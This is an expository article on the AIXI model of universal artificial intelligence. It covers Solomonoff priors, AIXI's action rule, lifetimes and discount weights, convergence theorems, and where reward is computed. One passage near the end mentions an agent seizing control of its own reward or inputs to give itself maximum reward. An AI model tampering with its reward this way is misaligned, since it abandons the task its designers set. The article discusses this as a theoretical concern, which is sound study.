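# Reward, goal systems and geometric discounting in AIXI and related agents

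## Agents, environments and reward

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act well in an environment it knows nothing about beforehand. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced it in 2000. It combines Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which weighs every computable explanation of some data by its simplicity, with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. Researchers call the resulting field universal artificial intelligence, and its current textbook is *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence that runs through and beyond human-level systems.

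*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) motivates AIXI with a thought experiment about unlimited computing power. A machine with such power could play perfect chess by searching the whole game, but it still wouldn't know how to drive a car or survive in nature, because nobody has stated those problems exactly. Hutter proposes AIXI as an exact statement, in which the agent should maximize its expected reward in whatever environment it finds itself. This leaves open where the reward comes from and how to add up an endless sequence of rewards. Stating these questions precisely requires some formal definitions.

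### The loop of action and percept

At each step t, an agent sends an action a_t to an environment, which sends back a percept e_t. In the standard setting, a percept consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t. The observation is ordinary information, and the reward is a number, here between 0 and 1, that indicates how well things are going for the agent.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the loop between agent and environment with the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise, and the next round begins with two new coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and everything that tosses coins and hands out money is the environment. The observation is the number of heads,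 and the reward is 1 (a dollar) for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one.

With fair coins, the game looks like this:

| Guess | Reward if 0 heads (probability 1/4) | Reward if 1 head (probability 1/2) | Reward if 2 heads (probability 1/4) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

(Legg and Hutter's own formula for the game contains a small slip. It assigns the whole probability of a wrong guess to each of the two wrong outcomes, so the probabilities add up to more than 1. The table splits that probability between them.)

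The history is everything that has passed between agent and environment so far, written a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 and so on. Legg and Hutter let the environment move first, while Hutter's 2003 paper and most later work let the agent move first, but the order makes no substantive difference. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and so is "guess 1 until two heads have come up three times running, then guess 2". A policy may also randomise, giving a probability for each action.

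An environment, like a policy, assigns probabilities. Given any history and next action, it gives the probability of each possible percept. The probability of a whole history is the product of these probabilities and the policy's probabilities at each step. If the player always guesses 1 and the coins are fair, two wins in a row have probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The environment's probabilities may depend on the entire history, so the coins in round 1,000 may depend on what the player guessed in round 3. Most of reinforcement learning makes a much stronger assumption, usually that the current state summarises everything relevant in the history.

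If the agent knows the environment, it can calculate the best policy. For fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time. If each coin instead lands heads with probability p, two heads have probability p² and one head has probability 2p(1−p), so guessing 2 is better once p exceeds 2/3. A player who does not know p has to learn it from the tosses, and a fully general agent starts without knowing that its environment involves coins.

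### Weighing every environment by its simplicity

Solomonoff's answer to ignorance of this kind was to keep every computable hypothesis and give the simpler ones more weight. Imagine a universal computer, one that can run any program, and choose its program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Every further bit halves the chance of hitting on a particular program, so a program ℓ bits long turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the total chance that the output begins with x:

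M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

A string of a trillion zeros has a high prior probability for its length, because a very short program can print it with a loop. A typical irregular string of the same length has a negligible prior probability, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print it. For an environment ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that prints ν's number in a fixed list of all the environments under consideration.

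Hutter carried Solomonoff's idea over from strings, which an observer can only watch, to environments, which react to actions. The universal mixture, written ξ (the Greek letter xi, hence the last two letters of AIXI), is the weighted sum

ξ(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e_1 … e_t ‖ a_1 … a_t).

The double bar means "when the agent takes these actions". Each environment ν in the list contributes the probability it gives to the percepts, multiplied by its weight 2^(−K(ν)). The list contains every computable environment, as well as environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can remove all the programs that at some point stop sending percepts. A hypothesis may therefore assign some probability, called the semimeasure loss, to there being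 no next percept.

A toy version with two environments shows how the mixture learns. Say that one has fair coins and a complexity of 10 bits, and that the other has coins that land heads 80% of the time and a complexity of 12 bits. (These figures are invented for the example.) The weights are then 2^(−10) and 2^(−12), a ratio of four to one in favour of fair coins. Now both coins come up heads in the first round and again in the second. Fair coins give this a probability of 0.25 each time, the biased coins 0.64, and the balance shifts accordingly:

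| Rounds seen, all with two heads | Share of weight on biased coins | Probability of 1 head next | Probability of 2 heads next | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 2 |

After two rounds the agent changes its guess. It divides the mixture's probability for a longer history by the mixture's probability for the history so far. This division already applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, so the agent has no separate learning procedure.

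The weights depend on the choice of universal computer. Legg and Hutter note that switching computers changes K by at most a constant, the length of the program one machine needs to simulate the other, and they expect this constant to be small for reasonable machines. But an unreasonable choice can do lasting harm to an agent's behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that under some universal priors, AIXI will follow a given policy forever, even a poor one, as long as the policy's value does not fall too low.

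Some priors put heavy weight on environments in which any departure from a particular policy ends all reward, so an agent with such a prior never departs from that policy. Aslanides calls these priors dogmatic in *AIXIjs*, a web demonstration of AIXI and related agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, because its hypotheses arguably include the most general environments there are.

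### AIXI's rule for choosing actions

A mixture only predicts. To act, the agent also needs a quantity to maximise, and AIXI maximises value: the expected sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a discount weight. The weights γ_1, γ_2, … are non-negative numbers, one for each step, with a finite total. Write h for the history before step t. AIXI then takes the action

a_t = argmax_{a_t} lim_{m→∞} Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (γ_t r_t + … + γ_m r_m) · ξ(e_t … e_m | h, a_t … a_m).

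The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- ξ(e_t … e_m | h, a_t … a_m) is the probability that the mixture, updated on the history, gives to one imagined run of percepts up to step m, if the agent takes the actions listed.
- γ_t r_t + … + γ_m r_m is the discounted reward the agent would collect along that run.
- Each Σ adds up over the percepts that might arrive at a step, and so turns these totals into an expectation.
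- Each max stands for a later choice by the agent itself, on the assumption that it will then choose as well as it can. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent will see e_t before it has to pick a_{t+1}.
- The limit pushes the last step m of the look-ahead out without end.
- The argmax at the front returns the action with the highest result, rather than the result.

The Two Coins Game needs little of this apparatus, since a guess has no effect on later tosses and the best guess is the likeliest number of heads. Legg and Hutter give another example, in which planning ahead earns more reward. An agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest, for a small reward, or climb, for none. From the top it always slides down, for a larger reward. Resting for the first two steps earns 1/32 + 1/64, a little under 0.05. Climbing and then sliding earns 0 and then 0.25. An agent that maximised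 only its next reward would rest forever. The second max in AIXI's formula makes climbing score higher than resting.

No computer can run this rule exactly, because K is uncomputable. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for a given output, one would have to know which shorter programs will run forever without producing it, and no general method can determine that. Legg and Hutter add that even if K were computable, calculating the expectations would be infeasible in practice. Each round of the Two Coins Game has nine possible continuations (three guesses times three outcomes), so looking 20 rounds ahead means considering more than 10^19 sequences. Hutter's 2003 paper describes a computable relative, AIXItl, which is restricted to programs of length l and time t per step, but its computing time grows in proportion to t · 2^l. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*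 accordingly presents the model as a formal picture of what AI should be constructing, rather than a blueprint. The model is useful as an ideal about which one can prove theorems.

### Who computes the reward?

In Legg and Hutter's description of the Two Coins Game, the environment both tosses the coins and gives the reward. The agent receives the reward as part of its percept, and the goal is, in their words, "implicitly defined by the environment". Giving the agent a different task, such as guessing wrong as often as possible, requires specifying a different environment, even though the coins behave the same way.

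One can also separate the game's goal from the environment's dynamics. The environment then only tosses the coins and reports the number of heads. A separate component, the goal system, reads the history, compares the last guess with the last count, and outputs 1 or 0. It computes a utility function, u. Aslanides generalises this by replacing r_t in the value with u(e_t | h, a_t), the utility of the new percept given the history and the action, and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. An ordinary reward-maximising agent is the special case in which u returns the reward contained in the percept.

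In this game, the two designs give the same numbers at every step and therefore the same best policy. Researchers disagree about whether the choice between them matters in other cases, such as when an agent can interfere with its reward signal. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the original AIXI covers only agents that maximise an external reward signal. They think a utility function that users can specify could be important for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

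### What keeps the total finite?

Suppose the Two Coins Game never ends, the coins are fair, and every reward counts the same whenever it comes. A player who always guesses 1 expects half a dollar per round, and a player who always guesses 2 expects a quarter, so their expected totals after n rounds are n/2 and n/4 dollars. Both totals grow to infinity with n, so a rule that picks the policy with the highest expected total ranks the two equally, although the first earns twice as much per round on average. Every guess has at least a 1/4 chance of being right, so every policy has an infinite expected total in this game, and maximising total reward rules out none of them.

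Discount weights with a finite sum solve this problem. If Γ_1 is the sum of all the weights, always guessing 1 has value Γ_1/2 and always guessing 2 has value Γ_1/4, so the first policy is again worth twice as much as the second. The most common choice is geometric discounting, which uses weights γ, γ², γ³, ... for a fixed γ between 0 and 1 and keeps the value of any policy at or below γ/(1−γ). But Legg and Hutter observe that the weights also determine how much a reward now is worth relative to a later one, which introduces a preference about time that may be unintended.

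Total reward can be finite without discount weights. In 2003, Hutter gave the agent a finite lifetime of m steps because the limit for an infinite lifetime might not exist. Legg and Hutter allowed only reward-summable environments, in which the total reward over all time never exceeds 1. This excludes their own Two Coins Game if the agent plays it forever and earns a dollar per win.

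## Fixed lifetimes and geometric discounting, 2000 to 2007

In 2003, Hutter gave AIXI a fixed lifetime of m steps. The agent maximises the expected undiscounted sum r_1 + … + r_m, so a reward at the last step counts as much as one at the first. If no reward exceeds R, the total can't exceed mR, so it is finite. At step k the agent looks ahead over the m − k + 1 steps that remain, a number Hutter calls its horizon. He described the choice of horizon as the only significant arbitrariness in the model.

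### Choosing a lifetime

The horizon is easy to choose for some tasks. Hutter gives the example of a long series of chess games, where each move is one step and the only reward is a 1 for each game won. An agent whose horizon is much longer than a typical game tries to win as many games as it can, as quickly as it can. More generally, if the environment consists of independent episodes of at most l steps, every agent that looks at least l steps ahead picks the same actions, however large m is.

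Most environments don't break up like this, so someone has to choose the lifetime m. Hutter points out that people rarely know an agent's lifetime in advance, because how long they keep it running depends on how well it performs. For the same reason, they don't want to wait much longer for slightly better results. But an agent that maximises the undiscounted sum of its rewards will wait until step m for a reward that is one per cent larger.

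Letting the lifetime m grow without limit seems to avoid having to choose a value for it. Hutter showed how to define such an agent when the number of possible actions is finite. At each step, it takes an action that the fixed-lifetime agent would take for infinitely many values of m. At least one such action must exist because there are infinitely many lifetimes and only finitely many actions.

But he also described an environment in which this agent earns nothing. Each day the agent either works, for no reward, or takes a holiday, for a reward of 1, and s days of work in a row entitle it to s² days of holiday. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. Working for two days and resting for four, over and over, would bring in only about 73. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, the best plan is to work for the first 100. The longer the lifetime, the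 later the first day off, and an agent with an unlimited lifetime works forever for a total reward of 0, the worst possible result. (Hutter's heading for this passage is "Immortal agents are lazy", although the agent in it never stops working.)

Maximising the average reward per step over an infinite lifetime doesn't help either. In simple environments the average exists, but the rewards in any finite stretch of time don't affect it. An agent could waste its first million steps and still match the average of an agent that did well from the start.

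Hutter ended the discussion undecided. He thought the choice might hardly matter as long as m is large and simple to describe, such as 2^(2^16), a number with nearly 20,000 digits, but that it might also turn out to be a central topic for planning in any AI system.

### The geometric bound

Geometric discounting keeps the total reward finite without fixing a last step. Hutter justifies it by the agent's unknown lifetime. If the agent survives each step with probability γ, it is still running i steps from now with probability γ^i, so a reward that far ahead should count γ^i times as much as a reward now.

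Seen from the present step, the weights are then 1, γ, γ² and so on. (In AIXI's formula the weights from step t on are γ^t, γ^(t+1), …. Dividing them all by γ^t changes every policy's value by the same factor and leaves the ranking alone.) To add up the first n weights, call their sum S_n and write γ times the sum underneath:

S_n = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1)

γ·S_n = γ + γ² + … + γ^(n−1) + γ^n

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1−γ)·S_n = 1 − γ^n, so S_n = (1−γ^n)/(1−γ). As n grows, γ^n approaches 0 and the sum approaches 1/(1−γ). If each reward is at most R, the discounted total is at most R/(1−γ).

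Multiplying the discounted total by 1−γ brings it back to the range from 0 to R. The weights then add up to 1, so the value is a weighted average of future rewards. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, a player who always guesses 1 expects a discounted total of 10 if γ = 0.95 and 50 if γ = 0.99. Multiplying by 1−γ turns both totals into 1/2, the expected reward per round.

The first n steps carry a share 1 − γ^n of the total weight and all later steps carry the remaining γ^n, so γ determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks.

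| γ | Largest possible total if R = 1 | Steps until half the weight is left | Steps until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

With γ = 0.95, rewards after the next 90 steps can change the value by at most 1% of its maximum. The choice of threshold is a convention, and the effective horizon is 90 steps with a threshold of 1% but 14 steps with a threshold of 50%.

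Geometric weights also solve the problem of the endless worker. If every stretch of work has the same length, an agent with γ = 0.95 does best by repeatedly working for 5 days and resting for 25, while an agent with γ = 0.99 does best by working for 11 days and resting for 121. How long an agent works before resting therefore depends on the choice of γ. Hutter objects to geometric discounting on these grounds, since it replaces the arbitrary number m with another arbitrary time scale, 1/(1−γ).

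The bound also depends on the rewards being bounded. If they double at each step (1, 2, 4, 8, …) and γ = 0.95, the discounted rewards are 1, 1.9, 3.61, 6.86, …, each 1.9 times the one before, and their sum is infinite. With γ = 0.4 the sum is only 5, but it would be infinite if the rewards tripled at each step. In general, the sum is infinite if rewards grow by a factor of 1/γ or more per step.

Rewards that grow more slowly can have a finite discounted total even without an upper limit. With γ = 0.95, for example, the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4, … have a discounted total of 1/(1−γ)² = 400. So for one known sequence of rewards, an upper limit is sufficient but not necessary for a finite total. An agent that is unsure which environment it is in must account for every rate of growth it considers possible, which for AIXI includes every computable rate.

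### A quick agent and a patient one

Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), uses an example to show how much the choice of γ can matter. One agent immediately finds a way to earn 0.5 per step and sticks to it. A second agent spends 90 steps looking for something better, averaging 0.1 per step, and then earns 1 per step from step 91 on.

After 100 steps the quick agent has 50 and the patient agent has 19. They are tied at 81 after step 162, and after 1,000 steps the patient agent leads by 919 to 500. With a fixed lifetime m, which agent did better depends only on m.

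Under geometric discounting, the quick agent's value, multiplied by 1−γ as above, is 0.5 for every γ. The patient agent earns 0.1 over the first 90 steps, which carry a share 1 − γ^90 of the weight, and 1 over the rest, which carry γ^90. Its value is

0.1·(1 − γ^90) + γ^90 = 0.1 + 0.9·γ^90.

This exceeds 0.5 when γ^90 is greater than 4/9, and so when γ is greater than the 90th root of 4/9, about 0.991.

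| γ | Quick agent | Patient agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

An agent with γ = 0.99 would reject the patient strategy, even though that strategy earns twice as much at every step from the 91st onward. Legg uses the example to argue that one should state one's preferences about time before defining an optimal agent. He considers mathematical convenience a major advantage of geometric weights and uses them in his own learning algorithm, but he does not specify particular weights in his account of AIXI.

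### A horizon that stays constant

For every effective horizon, there is a task that needs a longer one. Choosing γ = 0.995 would handle the 90-step search in Legg's example, but a 900-step search would then cause the same problem. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) gives the example of games, where an effective horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but definitely not for chess.

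Geometric discounting limits the agent to the same horizon at every age. After each step the remaining weights are the old ones multiplied by γ, so their proportions never change. An agent with γ = 0.95 that must choose between a reward of 0.0001 now and a reward of 1 in 200 steps will take the 0.0001, because the later reward is worth only 0.95^200, or about 0.000035. It would make the same choice after a million steps of experience, even if by then it were certain that the larger reward would come. However much it has learned about its environment, it gives almost no weight to anything more than 90 steps away.

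Moving γ towards 1 lengthens the horizon, but the problem of the infinite lifetime returns in the limit. In the holiday example, the best stretch of work grows as γ approaches 1, and in the limit the agent never rests. The designer has to choose a γ below 1 in advance, and Hutter notes that nothing in the theory determines which.

### Weights that lengthen the horizon

The constant horizon comes from the geometric form of the weights. AIXI's formula only needs weights with a finite sum, and Hutter had already introduced a value with general weights in 2002. His 2006 paper compares several kinds by how far ahead they make an agent look. It measures the effective horizon at step k as the number of steps until half of Γ_k, the weight remaining from step k on, is gone. (The paper's introduction gives the geometric horizon as roughly ln(1/γ), which would shrink as γ approaches 1. This looks like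 a slip, since the paper's own table has ln 2 / ln(1/γ).)

| Weights | γ_k | Γ_k | Effective horizon at step k | At step 100 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime (here m = 10,000) | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − k + 1 | (m − k + 1)/2 | about 4,950 | about 4,500 |
| Geometric (here γ = 0.95) | γ^k | γ^k/(1−γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | 14 | 14 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/k | k | 100 | 1,000 |
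| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k), from k = 2 | about 1/ln k | about k² | about 10,000 | about 1,000,000 |

With a fixed lifetime, the agent becomes more short-sighted as it ages. With geometric weights, its horizon stays the same, and with the quadratic and near-harmonic weights, its horizon grows.

The quadratic row is easy to check, because each weight is a difference of two fractions:

1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1).

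In the sum of the weights from step k on, the −1/(k+1) from the first weight cancels the +1/(k+1) from the second, and so on, leaving Γ_k = 1/k. From step 2k on, the remaining weight is Γ_2k = 1/(2k), half as much, so the other half lies in the k steps from k to 2k − 1. At step 10, for instance, the total remaining weight is 0.1, of which steps 10 to 19 hold 0.05. The agent's horizon at step k is therefore k steps if it ends when half the weight remains, and 99k steps if it ends when 1% remains.

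These weights give a different answer to Legg's example at different ages. Suppose that at step k an agent has to choose between the quick agent's rewards and the patient agent's. After 90 steps the share of weight left is Γ_(k+90)/Γ_k = k/(k+90), so the patient option is worth 0.1 + 0.9·k/(k+90). This exceeds 0.5 once k is greater than 72. An agent with quadratic weights takes the quick option when young and the patient one from step 73 on, whereas an agent with geometric weights makes the same choice at every age. (Since each weight belongs to a fixed date, the change with age doesn't make the agent abandon its earlier plans.)

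Hutter found a horizon proportional to the agent's age natural, remarking that people of age k usually don't plan their lives for more than perhaps the next k years. It also removes the need to choose a time scale in advance, whether m or 1/(1−γ), because the agent's age provides one. Some arbitrariness remains, since weights of the form k^(−1−ε) give such a horizon for any positive ε, but the proportion depends on ε. With ε = 1 the agent looks about k steps ahead, and with ε = 1/2 about 3k.

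In 2003 Hutter acknowledged that a horizon proportional to age might serve every practical need, but he was uncomfortable building any such limit into the theory. He favoured giving step k the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of k. A number such as 2^(2^100) is enormous but has a very short description, so that step gets a far larger weight than any smooth formula would give it. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function. A designer using these weights can still imitate a more short-sighted agent by making the rewards shrink with time. By 2006 Hutter was recommending quadratic weights instead.

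### Discounted value and average reward

His reasons included a theorem about what happens in the long run. Take some fixed sequence of rewards. Its average reward is the limit of (r_1 + … + r_m)/m as m grows. Its discounted value at step k is

V_k = (γ_k r_k + γ_(k+1) r_(k+1) + …) / Γ_k,

a weighted average of the rewards from step k on. Now suppose that the rewards are bounded, that the weights have a finite sum, and that no weight is larger than the one before it. If the average reward has a limit, and V_k also has a limit as k grows, then the two limits are equal. Apart from these conditions, both the weights and the rewards are arbitrary.

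Whether the limits exist depends on how fast the horizon grows. Three sequences of rewards, each made up of alternating runs of 1s and 0s, bring out the differences:

| Rewards | Average reward | V_k, geometric | V_k, quadratic | V_k, near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | alternates between 1/(1+γ) and γ/(1+γ) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
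| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 | swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

In the second row, the runs eventually become much longer than any constant horizon. At the start of a long run of 1s or 0s, an agent with geometric weights gives almost no weight to the rewards that follow the run. The horizon under quadratic discounting grows in proportion to k, while the runs grow only like the square root of k, so V_k averages over more and more runs. In the third row, the runs also grow in proportion to k, and only the near-harmonic horizon grows faster.

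Hutter proves that if the horizon grows at least in proportion to k, then V_k has a limit whenever the average reward does. His proof uses Γ_k/γ_k as the horizon, which is k + 1 for quadratic weights and 1/(1−γ) for geometric ones. If the horizon grows at most in proportion to k, the average reward has a limit whenever V_k does. Whenever the weights violate one of these conditions, some sequence of rewards makes the corresponding implication fail. With quadratic weights the horizon grows in proportion to k, so both conditions hold and each limit exists exactly when the other does.

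The proof of the first implication rewrites the discounted value in terms of ordinary averages. Let δ_j = γ_j − γ_(j+1) be the drop in weight after step j. No drop is negative, and adding up all the drops from step i on gives back γ_i. The discounted sum from step k is therefore the same as the sum, over all j from k on, of δ_j times the plain total r_k + … + r_j. Each plain total is a difference between two averages, one up to step j and one up to step k − 1, multiplied by their numbers of steps. If all these averages lie within ε of a limit α, it follows that V_k lies within

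(1 + 2kγ_k/Γ_k)·ε

of α. For quadratic weights kγ_k/Γ_k equals k/(k+1), which is less than 1, so the error is below 3ε and vanishes as the averages settle down. For geometric weights the ratio is (1−γ)k. It grows without limit, and the guarantee is lost.

The condition that weights never increase also matters. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and the weights are zero at every odd step, V_k is 0 for every k because only steps without reward have any weight, but the average reward is still 1/2.

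The theorem compares two ways of scoring the same sequence of rewards. It does not imply that agents with different discounts will receive the same rewards, because they will often choose different actions. Legg's two agents have average rewards of 0.5 and 1, and their discounted values at late steps agree with those averages for every γ. But an agent has to choose between the two agents' strategies at step 1, when an agent with γ = 0.95 prefers the one with the lower average.

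### Unbounded rewards and algorithmic priors

Hutter's theorem, like the geometric bound, assumes bounded rewards. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) shows that this assumption is much harder to give up for an agent with beliefs like AIXI's than for an agent that knows its environment.

De Blanc considers an agent that gives an input to an unknown environment and receives an output. The agent's hypotheses are computable functions from inputs to outputs, and it gives positive probability to each one that fits the inputs and outputs it has seen. A utility function assigns a number to each output. The probabilities needn't be computable, but de Blanc requires that some positive computable function lie below them. The weights 2^(−K(ν)) of the universal mixture satisfy this condition because, although K is uncomputable, an upper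 bound on K is easy to compute and gives a lower bound on the weight.

Under these conditions, a computable utility function has finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. A bounded function has finite expected utilities because the average of numbers between two limits lies between the same limits. If the function is unbounded, the expected utility of every input is undefined.

The reason is that short programs can name very large numbers. Say that some hypothesis takes 50 bits to describe and promises a utility of 10^(10^10). (The figure of 50 bits is invented for illustration.) Its weight is 2^(−50), about one part in 10^15, which does almost nothing to reduce a number with ten billion digits. The proof turns this observation into a general construction:

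1. Fix an input that the agent hasn't tried yet. Its expected utility is a sum over hypotheses, in which each contributes its probability times the utility of the output it predicts.
2. Go through the list of all programs. For each program that halts with some number, build a hypothesis that agrees with everything observed so far and, for the new input, searches for an output whose utility is at least that large, ignoring its sign. Because the utility function is computable and unbounded, the search always succeeds.
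3. The utilities of these hypotheses grow as fast as the largest numbers that programs can produce, and hence faster than any computable function. Their probabilities can't shrink that fast, because a positive computable function lies below them.
4. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute an amount of at least 1 in size. A sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

Discounting over time doesn't help here, because the problem can arise within a single step. Suppose the environment in the Two Coins Game also sets the stake, with no upper limit. Each guess can then have an infinite expected reward in the first round, and multiplying it by γ or any other positive weight leaves it infinite. If the reward at each step has a limit, suitable weights can keep the total finite even when that limit grows over time. For example, rewards of at most 2^t at step t, with weights of 3^(−t),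 give a total of at most 2.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result from a single input to an agent that repeatedly interacts with its environment. If the utility function is unbounded and computable and depends only on what the agent perceives, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies. De Blanc acknowledges in the abstract that the proof needs "maybe one not-so-plausible assumption" besides the plausible ones.

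There are several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The theorem does not cover utility functions that depend on more than the agent's percepts, though de Blanc thinks the argument may extend to some of them. The utility function could also be uncomputable. For example, if the utility of each sequence of percepts is the Kolmogorov complexity of that sequence, the function is unbounded, but every policy has a finite expected utility. Or one could consider only some of the computable environments, but this would sacrifice the generality for which Hutter introduced the universal mixture.

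De Blanc considers a bounded utility function the simplest remedy, since it guarantees convergence. If each reward is at most R, geometric weights keep the total from exceeding R/(1−γ), and a lifetime of m steps keeps it from exceeding mR. In reward-summable environments, the total is at most 1 by definition. Each bound gives every policy a finite value under the universal mixture, but whether any policy attains the highest value is a separate question.

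## Whether the goal belongs to the environment, 2004 to 2010

Bounded rewards keep every policy's value finite, whichever component computes the rewards. In 2007, Legg and Hutter considered which component should compute them. They informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) had already argued that the intelligence of an agent without an objective would have no observable consequences. The agent therefore has to get a goal from somewhere, and a tester has to be able to change it.

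### Why Legg and Hutter chose a reward channel

Legg and Hutter reject building the goal into the agent because this limits each agent to one goal. A machine built to win at chess, for example, could be tested only on chess. A tester could instead explain the goal in words, but only to an agent that already understands language well. That is too much to assume in a general definition, since even a dog or a cat understands little of an explanation.

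Legg and Hutter get around the problem the way animal trainers do with treats. They give the agent a reward signal with the simplest possible meaning, which is that higher is better. The agent's built-in goal is always to maximise this signal, but the tester decides what produces it. Similarly, a dog's goal is fixed in a narrow sense, perhaps to get more treats, but the trainer can make the treats depend on any trick the dog can learn. Legg and Hutter describe the reward channel as a blend of a built-in goal and one explained to the agent.

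They mention a drawback of this method when they discuss intelligence tests for animals. If an animal has to find out from rewards what the task is, its score combines two abilities, learning the task and solving it. A rat that does badly in a maze may be bad at mazes, or it may not have discovered that there is food at the end.

This is an argument for a reward channel, but it doesn't settle what should send the reward. Legg and Hutter have the environment send it, but a separate component could send the same signal.

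### Inside the body, outside the agent

Legg and Hutter took their framework from reinforcement learning. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (1998), counts anything the agent can't change at will as part of the environment, even if it sits inside the same body. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore part of its environment, and so is the circuit that computes its reward. Sutton and Barto always place this computation outside the agent because it defines the agent's task, and an agent that could change it at will would have no real task left.

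Animals seem to be a problem for this picture, since nothing in the outside world sends them rewards. Singh, Lewis and Barto address this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009) by dividing the environment in two, as Singh, Barto and Chentanez had done in 2004. The external environment contains the food and the predators. The internal environment is all of the animal's body except the agent, which is only the part that learns and chooses. A critic in the internal environment turns sensations into rewards, so the agent's rewards still come from outside it.

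Legg and Hutter reach a similar position in reply to an objection. Their definition covers only reward-summable environments, and critics found it unrealistic to expect the whole universe to respect a limit on the total reward it hands out. Legg and Hutter answer that, strictly speaking, reward is an interpretation of the environment's state, and that the universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. In humans the interpretation happens internally, as when someone touches something hot and feels pain. This might suggest making reward part of the agent. But an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum all the time, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs. (An agent that controls its own inputs can also get around a goal mechanism, as Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, later showed.)

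They conclude that a more accurate framework would have three parts: an agent, an environment and a separate goal system, which interprets the environment's state and rewards the agent. Any limit on total reward would then apply to the goal system and not restrict the environment. They don't use this framework, however, because they consider it sufficient for their purposes to treat the goal system as part of the environment.

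### Translating one design into the other

For a known environment, folding the goal system in loses nothing. Let ν be an environment that sends only observations, and let u be a utility function that gives every history a number between 0 and 1. Define a new environment μ, which sends observations and rewards, by

μ(o_t r_t | history, a_t) = ν(o_t | a_1 o_1 … a_t) if r_t = u(a_1 o_1 … a_t o_t), and 0 otherwise.

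An agent that maximises u in ν and an agent that maximises reward in μ then face the same problem:

1. The new environment is a proper one. Each observation comes with exactly one possible reward, so μ's probabilities for the next percept add up to 1 because ν's do.
2. The policies match. In any history that μ can produce, the actions and observations already fix the rewards. A policy for μ can therefore be rewritten as a policy for ν that works out the rewards for itself.
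3. The values match. Under matching policies, every sequence of actions and observations has the same probability in μ as in ν, and the same numbers go with it. The expected discounted sums are therefore equal, whatever the discount weights.

If ν and u are both computable, so is μ. A program for μ can contain a program for each of them, so K(μ) is at most K(ν) + K(u) plus a constant.

The reverse translation starts with any environment that sends observations and rewards. It treats the whole percept, including the reward, as an observation and has u return the reward. At each step, u equals the original reward, so all the values are unchanged.

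This reverse translation keeps the reward signal under another name, though. If the signal is removed completely, u can depend only on the actions and the remaining observations, and the natural choice for u is the expected reward given these. This leaves the value of a policy that ignores rewards unchanged, because replacing each reward with its conditional expectation doesn't change the expected total. But a policy that learns from the rewards can't be carried over, since the information it used is gone.

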